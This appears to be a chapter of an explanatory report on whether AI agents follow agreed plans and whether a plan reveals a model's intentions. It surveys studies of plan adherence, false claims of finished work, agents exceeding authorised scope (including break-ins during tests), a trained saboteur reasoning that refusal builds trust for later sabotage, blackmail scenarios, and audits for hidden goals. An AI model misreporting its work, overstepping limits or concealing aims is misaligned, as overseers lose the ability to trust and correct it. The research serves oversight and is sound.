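A false report is probably the hardest failure for the manager to notice, because she usually learns about the other three from the agent's report.

### Coding agents with a four-phase plan

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) measured the first three parts in 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model fix reported bugs in real software. SWE-agent's usual plan has four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch. The researchers tested four models with this plan, with no plan, and with six variations of the plan.

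Each run received three scores. The steps score is the share of planned phases that occurred. The order score is the largest share of planned phases whose first occurrences followed the planned order. The extras score is the number of planned phases divided by the sum of that number and the number of kinds of unplanned action that occurred. The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three.

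Suppose the bookings agent does all five steps but loads the data before the manager's check, and also sorts the original sheet. Its scores would be:

```
steps      5/5 = 1.00
order      4/5 = 0.80
extras     5/6 = 0.83
overall    (1.00 × 0.80 × 0.83)^(1/3) = 0.87
```

This agent gets a high overall score, 0.87, even though it put unchecked data into the database and altered the one file it had agreed to leave alone. This happens because the formula gives every step and every extra the same weight. The score is therefore useful for comparing models, but a poor guide to whether a particular run kept to the agreement.

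The next table gives average scores from runs in which the agent received the usual plan again every five steps. In each cell, the first number is for runs that fixed the bug and the second for runs that didn't.

| Model | Steps | Order | Extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.83 / 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.81 / 0.80 | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.98 / 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.61 / 0.28 | 0.59 / 0.28 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
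| Devstral-small | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.80 / 0.81 |

The models fell short in different ways. Devstral-small did nearly everything in order but added things that weren't in its plan. DeepSeek-R1 added nothing, but in its unsuccessful runs it completed only about a quarter of the phases, and stopping early left it little opportunity to go beyond its plan.

Most of the extras were harmless. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often ran the project's existing tests, which is good practice although the plan didn't mention it. When the researchers added these tests to the plan, both models scored 1.00 for extras.

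A high score also doesn't show that the agent was following the plan. Without a plan, Devstral-small still went through the same four phases in most runs. A better test is to ask for something the model wouldn't otherwise do, so the researchers told the agents to patch the code before reproducing the bug. Devstral-small's order score fell to 0.75 in successful runs and 0.71 in the others, and an agent that does all four phases but ignores the new order scores 0.75.

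All four models fixed fewer bugs without the plan. But only Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan significantly more closely in successful runs than in failed ones. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easier bugs, which may have been a sensible shortcut. On 31 tasks from a harder benchmark, overall adherence was 13% lower on average. Newer models may follow plans more closely than these four.

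### Web agents with human-written plans

A low score can mean that the agent ignored a good plan or couldn't carry it out. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) separates planning from execution using 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest GameStop and setting it as the home store. It compares plans by GPT-5-nano with short reference plans derived from steps that human experts had marked as essential.

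The model's plans covered most of the steps in the human plans. Of the human steps, 60.6% had a direct match, 29.5% appeared as several smaller steps, 5.7% appeared in part and 4.2% were missing. But the model's plans averaged 5.5 steps, compared with three in the human plans, and 29.4% of the model's steps matched no human step.

When the researchers then gave the agent the human plans, it completed every step in only 38.5% of them, even though the plans averaged three steps. In the main tests, about one action in six took place outside the website the task required, often because the agent had got stuck and searched the web instead. In the laboratory, the equivalent would be searching the web for Chen's full name because the staff directory didn't open.

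Many of these failures look like a lack of skill. When the agent tried to jump straight to a page, 32% of its attempts led to one that didn't exist. GPT-5-nano is a small model, though Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed even fewer tasks. The rates also depend on GPT-5-nano's own judgement of whether each step was complete, and Aghzal and colleagues checked that judgement by hand for only some of the results.

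### Standing instructions in real projects

Software developers often write a file of standing instructions, such as "new functions need tests", that an agent reads at the start of every session. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) collected such files from 268 projects and had a language model write small programs to check whether agents' changes complied. They could test 2,053 instructions this way. On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the changes it applied to. The average was 66.0% for GitHub Copilot, 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for OpenAI Codex.

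These figures are rough. The researchers inspected 94 of the checking programs, and only 71.3% tested the instruction correctly. Some were too strict, for instance requiring the exact file name that the instruction gave as an example. Others tended to report compliance when they had nothing to check. The method also misses instructions such as "run the style checker", which leave no trace in the finished files. It therefore measures the content of the work better than the order of the steps.

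### Claims that the work is finished

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents based on twelve recent models to review sets of files, including a software team's list of pending work, mathematical proofs and program code. The files were always short enough for the model to take in all at once. The researchers compared each agent's report with the record of what the agent had opened, and counted a file as read if the model had received even one line found only in that file.

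By this lenient standard, agents still left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The combined rate of these misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. In a further experiment, agents told to delegate work to other agents read more files, but 83% to 100% of the incomplete reviews were still misleading, depending on the model.

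Agents that falsely claimed to have done a complete review missed 58.2% of the faults the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. The researchers chose large, scattered collections of files partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce this behaviour, so these rates don't apply to agents' work in general. But they do show that the laboratory manager shouldn't rely on an agent's statement that it checked every row.

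Agents may falsely report success less often when their partner can check the result. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 1,730 failed customer-service conversations by agents from eight model families. The agent claimed success in 45% of the failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecommunications tasks, where the simulated customer could check the outcome for themselves. The telecommunications tasks may differ in other ways, and Advani calls for studying more such settings before concluding that checking is the cause. Still, giving the manager her own access to the database is an easy precaution.

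Having a second language model read the conversation is a weaker way to detect false successes. Advani tried five models as judges, with several kinds of instruction, and scored how well they separated false successes from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65, apparently because they took a confident closing message as evidence that the work was done.

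Developers also report the problem. Smyth and colleagues cite several system cards, the documents that companies publish about a new model's capabilities and risks. Anthropic scores its Claude 5 models on "false completion claims" in their cards, and acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on other agents' claims without verifying them. In the card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding work. Smyth and colleagues also cite Tang and colleagues' study of 20,574 coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misaligned episodes. The share of all sessions with inaccurate self-reports could be much smaller, because that figure counts only misaligned episodes.

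### Agents outside their authorised scope

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), in internal tests the model tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to do without checking back, and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done.

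The table lists this case with three others from the same year. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes the training run of 20 September and outlines the simulation by the UK AI Security Institute. The rates for the simulation come from a September report by The Next Web, and the number of agents in the July case comes from an August report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

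| Case | Permitted | Exceeded | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra, internal tests | Tasks within the user's limits | Continued without asking, and used outside tools when this was unsafe | No rate reported |
| Another OpenAI model, training run of 20 September | Work offline | Reached a public chatbot | One reported incident |
| GPT-6 Astra, UK government simulation | Act on the targets in scope | Attacked simulated targets outside the scope | 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
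| OpenAI agents, July cybersecurity test | Work in isolation | Broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | About 700 of some 1,200 agents |

These rates aren't comparable. The simulation ran with OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks switched off, so it doesn't show how often the released model would do the same. The agents in July were exchanging messages, so their actions were not 700 independent decisions. In the last three cases, a developer or tester set the limits, whereas in a shared plan both parties have accepted them.

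Mint reports that in the September training run, monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but about two and a half hours passed before the run stopped. The July case is also relevant to whether agents' reports are true. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. In their own study, they checked agents' reports against the record of tool calls, which only works if the agent can't alter the record.

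### Telling the causes apart

The bookings agent might load the data before the manager's check because the plan was bad, the agent lost track of it, or an obstacle called for a new one. Training may also have rewarded finishing over waiting, or the agent may have been pursuing a competing goal. Current evidence distinguishes a bad plan from poor execution fairly well, but only partly helps identify forgetting or obstacles. Outside experiments, it can hardly distinguish the effects of training from a competing goal.

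Researchers can test whether a plan is at fault by changing it and keeping the same agent. When Aghzal and colleagues supplied human-written plans, most runs still failed, so planning can't have been the only problem. Shuyang Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan generally led to worse results than no plan, perhaps because the models had learned a fuller routine and the plan disrupted it. DeepSeek-R1 also produced commands in the wrong format in 349 cases when the plan lacked the reproduction phase, and those runs eventually broke off.

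If agents depart from their plans because they forget them, reminders should help. Repeating the plan every five steps helped all four models fix more bugs, but only DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan more closely. The reminders may have helped the other three by keeping them focused on the bug.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested 15 models on the same kinds of task, given either in one complete message or in pieces over several turns. The models performed 39% worse on average when the task came in pieces, mainly because they became less reliable. Once a model went wrong, it tended not to recover.

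Geng Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models had kept their ability but misunderstood what the user meant. They report that a method aimed at this misunderstanding recovered much of the lost performance. Either explanation gives the manager a reason to gather her scattered remarks about the Chens and the cancelled bookings into one plan record before the agent starts.

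When an obstacle makes an agent change course, an error usually appears in the log first. Departing from the plan may then be right. When Aghzal and colleagues let their agent replan once after a failure, direct matches between its plans and the human ones fell from 60.6% to 56.1%, but it completed more steps and more tasks. Agents also persist when they should replan. About a third of the web agent's actions changed nothing on the page.

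The effect of training rewards is harder to isolate, because doing so requires comparing models that differ only in their training. Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways training could produce false reports. Graders may have rewarded convincing summaries of work that the model hadn't done. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that the model always did the work it reported, and so never learned to distinguish doing the work from claiming to have done it. Their experiment can't test either explanation.

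OpenAI's experience gives some support to the first. According to Smyth and colleagues, the company attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It then trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. GPT-6.1 Astra may involve a related trade-off. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* notes that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks but worse at staying within its limits. OpenAI plans to investigate the cause.

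Researchers can study the effect of a competing goal by giving an agent one. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike and colleagues have agents trade stocks in a simulation, where some stocks serve the assigned goal and others serve a competing one. An agent drifts through action if it buys the wrong stocks. It drifts through inaction if, after temporarily pursuing another goal, it fails to sell the stocks it bought for it. Similarly, the bookings agent might stop its work to write an urgent report for the manager and never return to the bookings.

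The researchers know about the competing goal because they introduced it. In ordinary use, the same departure from the plan could come from a habit the model acquired in training, and it is a separate question whether anyone can infer an intention from it.

### Why long plans are harder

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) counts an agent as maintaining its plan only if every step that can be scored happens in order. This standard gets harder to meet as plans get longer, because one missed or out-of-order step is enough to fail.

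If an agent follows each step of a plan with probability p, independently of the other steps, it follows all n steps with probability pⁿ. At 98% per step, it would follow every step of a 30-step plan about 55% of the time (0.98³⁰).

| Adherence per step | 5 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 90% | 55% | 13% |
| 99.5% | 98% | 86% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 97% | 90% |

To follow a 30-step plan throughout in 90% of runs, the agent would need to follow each step about 99.65% of the time.

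The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that departures from the plan are independent of each other. At 98% adherence per step, a 30-step plan has 0.6 departures on average. If no run has more than one departure, 60% of runs contain one and 40% follow the whole plan. If 2% of runs depart at every step and the rest never do, 98% follow the whole plan. The same average adherence per step could therefore mean that anywhere from 40% to 98% of runs follow the plan throughout.

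Departures from a plan probably cluster. If an agent doesn't recover from a wrong turn, as Laban and Hayashi found in conversations, one departure makes the next more likely. An agent that loses track of its plan as its context grows may also follow 99% of the early steps and far fewer of the late ones, so a rate measured on short plans would overstate how closely it follows long ones.

Agents may also fail on the same kind of instruction every time. In Voria and colleagues' study of standing instructions, agents followed 54.4% of instructions in every relevant change, 37.3% in none, and only 8.3% in some but not all. Some of this split was unavoidable because many instructions applied to only one or two changes. But even among instructions that applied to at least five changes, 86.2% were followed either always or never. If agents had a 60% chance of following each instruction in each change,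 at most about 9% would have been followed always or never.

Faulty checking programs probably account for part of the split, since a program that looks for the wrong file name will report a failure every time. But the gap between 9% and 86% is large, and it affects how the manager should test an agent. She would learn little from a single trial if departures were random, but if the agent regularly fails to wait for other people's checks, a trial with ten invented bookings would probably reveal this before the agent touched the real ones.

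## Does the plan show what a learned system intends?

Under the SharedPlans theory, an agent that believes it has an intention does have it. Grosz and Kraus made this an axiom for intentions-that and added similar axioms for basic actions and potential intentions.

The theory needs these axioms because many of its clauses concern beliefs about intentions. Let M be the laboratory manager, A the agent, and p the outcome that the bookings reach the database. The reasoning then runs as follows:

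```
MB( {M, A}, Int.Th(A, p) )     M and A mutually believe that A intends that p
Bel( A, Int.Th(A, p) )         so A believes that A intends that p
Int.Th( A, p )                 so, by the axiom, A intends that p
```

Without the axiom, the last line doesn't follow, and the two could satisfy the clause even if the agent has no such intention. The axiom is also only a one-way implication, so an agent could obey it and still have a further goal that it doesn't know about and never mentions.

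Designers can easily make the axiom true of an agent they write by hand. They have the program use one list of intentions both to choose its next action and to answer questions about what it intends. A language model has no such list. In training, a grader may reward the reply "I'll wait for your check" and separately reward finishing a job with a working database. Graders ordinarily see only outputs, so they can't reward a match between the internal states that produce the reply and those that produce the work. The states may still match, but the training procedure doesn't guarantee it.

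An experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that a model's reports and its behaviour can depend on different internal states. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced part of its internal representation of "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, but continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to do so. The researchers found much the same split across eight passages. An agent's answer about its aims could likewise come from a different state than its next command, although the experiment tested the language of a passage rather than an intention.

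### What "intends" could mean

According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account, the intentional stance, something has beliefs and goals, whatever happens inside it, if treating it as a rational agent with those beliefs and goals predicts its behaviour well. A chess player treats a computer opponent this way when she asks what it "wants" to capture. The laboratory manager treats the agent this way when she predicts that it will keep its list of removals because it wants the bookings to be right. If such predictions keep succeeding, the agent intends correct bookings in the only sense the account recognises.

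This suits everyday work, but it works less well when two goals predict the same behaviour. It is also less useful for some of the failures described earlier. If an agent falsely claims to have compared the database with the copy, knowing how training rewarded confident summaries may predict the claim better than any goal about bookings.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention by an agent's reasons. Suppose another action were guaranteed to cause the same outcome as the one the agent took. If that action would then be just as good for the agent, the agent intended to cause the outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she would no longer want to water them if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still want the fire if the car were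 certain to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy it.

In the laboratory, testers can use this definition to distinguish an agent that aims at correct bookings from one that aims at a report of zero duplicates. They guarantee one of these outcomes regardless of what the agent does, then watch whether its behavior changes.

| Guaranteed outcome | Agent that aims at correct bookings | Agent that aims at a report of zero duplicates |
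|---|---|---|
| The database will be correct | Stops removing rows | Keeps removing rows |
| The report will show zero duplicates | Keeps removing rows | Stops removing rows |

The definition also gives a sensible result for the row that belongs to Chen's colleague. An agent that mistakes that row for a duplicate doesn't intend to delete a genuine booking, because intention depends on what the agent believes.

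An agent may have several reasons for an action, none of them sufficient alone. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Alice gives to charity to help people, look good to her friends and save tax, but she would keep the money if she got only one of these benefits. The full definition of intention therefore uses the smallest set of outcomes that together explain the action. If an agent is working towards both the correct database and the clean report, a tester would have to guarantee both before it stopped. Checking every combination becomes impractical when there are many possible reasons.

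Since nobody can easily examine an AI system's beliefs, Ward and colleagues also give a definition of intention that uses only behaviour. Under this definition, an agent intended an outcome if holding that outcome fixed changes what the agent does. They prove that the two definitions agree when an agent always makes the best choice, however its situation changes, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. It is unclear whether language models come close enough to this ideal.

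In one test, Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but carried on when the user said "apple". In another, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. But they suggest that the model may not have connected the text with explosives until the user named one, or that the name may have led it to put being harmless ahead of being helpful. Either way, the added sentence did more than establish that the user already knew how to make C-4. Telling the bookings agent that the database is certain to be correct could have the same problem, because the agent might treat the message as an instruction to stop.

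Ward and colleagues' definition of intention does not cover intentions for the future. It can help explain why the agent is deleting rows on Wednesday, but the manager also needs to know whether the agent is committed to waiting on Thursday.

On a third account, an intention is an internal state that represents a goal and guides action toward it. This is closest to Bratman's view, in which an intention settles a question and shapes later planning. For the bookings, some state in the model would have to represent the manager's check as coming before the load, and altering that state would have to make the agent load early. Researchers have to test this by changing the state, because the word "check" could be active inside the model only because it appears in the agent's instructions. The account also has to specify how long a state must last to count as a commitment.

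Some people reject all three accounts for language models. Ward and colleagues cite the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who warns against applying words such as "believes" and "intends" to AI systems. If such systems have no intentions, the manager has no shared plan with the agent. She has her own plan, which she carries out partly by running the agent, and the record is text that helps control the agent. The arrangement isn't contracting out in Grosz and Kraus's sense either, since Tony did intend to make the noodles. A partner's duties, such as keeping the list of removals and reporting failures, would become product requirements, and only people or companies could be answerable for them.

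This position is coherent and makes little difference while the five steps go smoothly. It is harder to maintain when something happens that the plan doesn't cover. If the last 300 rows are unreadable, the manager has to predict what the agent will do about them. The most practical way may be to assume it has a particular goal, even if she doesn't believe that the goal is a mental state.

### The same steps for different goals

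The agent that aims at a report of zero duplicates would accept the manager's plan unchanged. It would copy the sheet, remove the duplicates and wait. If the manager then finds the deleted booking and asks for it back, an agent that aims at correct bookings restores the row. The agent that aims at zero duplicates might change the booking's time by a minute when restoring it, so that the matching rule doesn't count it and raise the total from zero to one.

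Until the check fails, the two agents leave identical records. A rule for updating odds shows why a longer series of successful steps wouldn't help:

```
odds after = odds before × P(behaviour | correct bookings)
                           ─────────────────────────────────
                           P(behaviour | zero duplicates)
```

Suppose the manager begins with odds of 9 to 1 that the agent aims at correct bookings. If both kinds of agent always follow the first three steps, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay at 9 to 1, however many times she watches. Suppose also that after a failed check, 90% of agents that aim at correct bookings would restore the row properly, compared with 30% of the others. One proper restoration raises her odds to 27 to 1, or about 96%. If 10% of agents that aim at correct bookings and 70% of the others would disguise the row, one disguised row lowers her confidence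 from 90% to about 56%. These figures are invented, but under any plan, behaviour is informative about a goal only where the possible goals would lead to different behaviour.

In an extreme case, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained a model to sabotage work at its developer, Anthropic, as described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. In a published transcript of a simulated conversation, an employee pressed the model to release another AI model without authorisation. It looked up the rule he had cited, found that it did not exist, and correctly refused. But its written reasoning had considered that refusing might build trust and give it more autonomy for sabotage later. Someone who saw only the refusal would have counted it as evidence of loyalty.

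A system can acquire an unintended goal through what researchers call goal misgeneralisation. It learns behaviour that earns a high score in training, but when conditions change, it pursues a different goal with the same skill. The best-known early experiments used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player avoids obstacles and collects a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved it elsewhere in 2022, the agent ran past it to the end. Ward and colleagues conclude that getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for the agent's behaviour, because the agent behaved the same way when the coin was directly in front of it. Agents trained with coins in many places did collect them.

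Those were small game-playing systems. Language models train on far more varied material, which should help for the same reason that moving the coin did, but no training covers every situation. Gurnee and colleagues describe a model, built by MacDiarmid and colleagues, that was trained first on documents about ways to cheat on coding tests and then on coding tasks. It learned to cheat on many tasks and misbehaved in ways that nobody had trained. Later safety training made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved as a coding agent, so its behaviour in chat was a poor guide to its behaviour when coding.

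The equivalent of moving the coin is a trial booking sheet with pairs of different people booked on the same instrument at the same hour. An agent can't satisfy both goals on that sheet.

### How an intention and a plan come apart

Most obviously, a plan can list everything the agent has agreed to do but omit an unstated goal that will affect how the agent does it. Adding detail to the plan helps only if the agent's outputs reveal that goal.

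Even when a goal is in the plan, the agent's action may come from a habit learned in training instead. Changing the plan can help reveal this, as in the coding study where researchers reversed two phases. In the bookings example, the manager could change the plan so that the agent keeps duplicates and marks them in red. This test matters because people use plans to decide how closely to watch an agent. Mozannar and colleagues expected planning together to let users monitor an agent less closely during the work, which is reasonable only if the plan is a good guide to the agent's actions.

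If the agent starts a new session on Thursday, it has only the saved text of the agreement, so any intention to wait for the check has to form again from that text. But the model's parameters normally stay the same between sessions, so a habit from training persists. This is almost the reverse of the stability Bratman expected of intentions.

Finally, the agent may agree because training rewards agreeing. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to prefer replies that match their own views. Suppose an agent accepts 98% of the plans it will follow and 96% of those it won't. Its acceptance is then almost no evidence of what it will do. The manager could propose a plan with a plain fault, such as loading the data before her check, and see whether the agent objects. If it accepts the faulty order as readily as the right one, its agreement to the right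 one gives her little evidence that it will follow it.

### Looking for plans inside the model

Researchers can test the third account of intention directly by finding a plan in a model's internal state and changing it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers did this with rhyming couplets in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku had an internal representation of "rabbit" before it wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead.

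Gurnee and colleagues repeated the idea with a new method, the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words an internal state makes the model more likely to output, now or later. For each layer of the model, they measured how small changes in the state at that layer affect the final state, and averaged the result over a thousand texts. With h as the state at a layer and W as the model's own conversion from final states to word scores, the calculation is:

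```
J           = average of (change in final state / change in h)
word scores = softmax( W · norm( J · h ) )
```

The norm and softmax steps only rescale the numbers. The output is a ranked list of words for each point in the text. The averaging is meant to pick out ideas the model could put into words in many contexts, not just the word it is about to output.

After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" before Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the second line, which ended in "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in the model's internal state, the line ended in "morning light" instead. The word before the rhyme also changed, so the planned ending had been shaping the words that led up to it.

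They also tested reasoning with an unstated middle step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to get from webs to spiders to eight. Replacing the unstated "spider" with "ant" changed the answer to six. Across 50 such prompts, replacing the middle step produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

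These results are strong because the researchers changed the internal state and observed the effect. They show that language models can hold a future output in an internal state that guides the outputs before it. But a rhyme is only a few words ahead. A commitment to wait for the manager would have to last through hundreds of commands and a night without activity, and these experiments don't show that a model can hold one for that long.

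The lens finds only ideas that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and it lists words without showing how they relate. A list containing "load", "check" and "before" could describe an agent that will wait or one that won't. Well-practised behaviour can also bypass the states the lens reads. When the model had to break lines at a certain width, it used the number of characters, but that number appeared in the lens only when someone asked for it.

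The work comes from Anthropic and mostly concerns its own models. Dehaene and Naccache discussed the work with one of the company's researchers while the report was still changing, partly in response to their questions (*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, 2026). This outside scrutiny is useful, but it isn't an independent replication of the experiments.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

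Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and this text may seem to show the purpose that a plan leaves out. The reasoning is faithful if it gives the considerations that actually led to the output.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so faithful reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Both models are old now, and written reasoning may be less faithful on questions a model can answer without much reasoning than on hard ones. Still, the result is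 a reason not to treat an agent's explanation as a complete list of its reasons.

Gurnee and colleagues studied how Sonnet 4.5 explains choices it didn't make. They asked it to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and lower food prices, then started its answer with the option it had rejected. In 88% of cases, the model argued for that option. When they started its answer with a factual error or another person's mistaken preference, it argued for the error only 3% of the time. So the model could correct a wrong beginning, but usually didn't when the choice contradicted its own preference. The lens showed "BUT" right after the forced choice, although almost none of the answers contained an objection.

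If the bookings agent explains why it chose a matching rule, it may similarly give a reasonable justification that played no part in the choice. This matters most if the manager wants to predict how the agent will handle a new kind of duplicate.

Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues suggests a closer connection between words and behaviour. They added a question to unfinished tasks, asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles. They didn't train it to do the tasks differently. In later tests without the question, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 means reporting an invented software bug as real. When they suppressed the internal representations of ethical words that the training had strengthened, the score rose to 0.22. The same suppression left the original model's score unchanged.

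How a model would answer a question can therefore affect what it does even when nobody asks. This supports using a model's stated reasons as evidence, particularly if its developers trained it this way. Any given explanation may still be incomplete, and on a second set of tests the suppression reversed only part of the improvement.

Internal evidence can also reveal a reason for good behaviour that a plan wouldn't contain. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive plans to shut it down that day and is having an affair. It didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, but in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the model's representations of words such as "fake" and "fictional", it mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 runs, or 7%.

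In most of the altered runs, the system still refused on ethical grounds, so recognising the test only partly explained its behaviour. The result still matters for trials like the one with invented bookings, because an agent may behave better on an obviously artificial sheet than on the real one.

### Audits for hidden objectives

In an audit, investigators look for a goal that a model doesn't disclose. To test whether audits work, researchers give a model a hidden goal and ask others to find it. Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high scores from the automated graders used in training by exploiting their supposed biases, such as rating recipes higher if they include chocolate, and to conceal that aim. Three of the four teams that investigated without knowing the goal found it. Those three had access to the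 model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model.

Gurnee and colleagues later applied their lens to this model. The lens showed the words "reward" and "bias" at the start of the model's answers, even when the question was 17 times 23, and never showed them in a version without the hidden goal. But the researchers already knew the goal, so they knew which two words to count. An auditor who didn't know it would have had to notice them among ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant".

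The model that had learned to cheat on coding tests gave a similar result. When it was asked for a routine program to validate credit card numbers, the lens's top words included "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". These words were already common after the model had trained on documents about cheating but before it had practised cheating on coding tasks. The lens may therefore have picked up a topic that the model associated with coding, which would be weaker evidence that it intended to cheat.

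In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a copy of the model built by Marks and colleagues for others to test. A single model can't show how well audits work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 for *AuditBench*. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or secret loyalty to a country. The researchers instilled each behaviour in some models through example conversations and in others through documents that described it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess.

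An automated investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

| Investigator's tools, besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model writes many openings of ordinary text for the tested model to continue | 58.0% |
| A second model sets up conversations in which the tested model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
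| A second model writes the first words of many answers for the tested model to finish | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations by a general-purpose auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changes to the model's internal state intended to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Even the best tools missed the behaviour in about two runs out of five. Success also depended heavily on how a model had acquired its behaviour. Text openings exposed more than 80% of behaviours learned from documents, but helped much less with those learned from example conversations. An investigator studying a real model wouldn't be told which kind it resembles. And since all 56 models had a hidden behaviour, the test doesn't show how often an investigator would wrongly report one in a model that had none.

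Deference to users is the hidden behaviour most relevant to agreeing on a plan. The investigator identified it in only 17 of 64 runs with ordinary chat, but in 41 with summaries of longer conversations. An agent that agrees too readily may look merely cooperative in a short exchange, including the one in which it accepts a plan.

Treutlein and colleagues did include harmless models. Their auditor, who does the same job for Anthropic's real models, had two hours to judge three saboteurs and two harmless models without knowing which was which. An auditing program had produced about 2,100 test conversations with its usual settings. He classified all five models correctly and was more than 97% sure of the saboteurs. The program's own summary and scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The program had flagged sabotage by the other two in its notes on individual conversations, but it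 lost this evidence when it combined thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder misbehaviour.

The researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to conceal anything, so the result shows that a person with good tools can catch a model that makes no effort to hide. The researchers list models that hide their aims or recognise tests as the next cases to try. The bookings manager can't run such an audit herself, so she has to rely on the developer's. That audit looks for sabotage and other serious misconduct, and probably wouldn't reveal a tendency to prefer tidy reports over correct bookings.

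### Are human partners any different?

One could object that this standard is too high, because Kate can't inspect Dan's brain either. She infers that he intends to make lasagna from his promise, his shopping and his past dinners. People, too, agree to things to please others, and they are unreliable about their own reasons. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and many explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. That looks much like Sonnet 4.5 arguing for the option it had turned down.

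The reply refutes the view that a partner's intentions must be directly visible. It also shows that the axiom about knowing one's own intentions is an idealisation even for people. But it doesn't show that the same words justify the same conclusion about a person and an AI agent. When Dan promises lasagna, Kate can draw on a lifetime of experience with people who make promises, remember them the next day and suffer if they break them. The agent uses the same language because it learned from text written by people like Dan, which leaves open whether memory, concern for its reputation or anything similar lies behind its promise.

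In other ways, the evidence about an agent can be better, because researchers can run experiments on a model that nobody could run on Dan. They can give it the same task a hundred times with no memory of previous attempts, change one detail each time, or replace its internal representation of a concept and see what it does. The manager's trial sheets are a small version of this.

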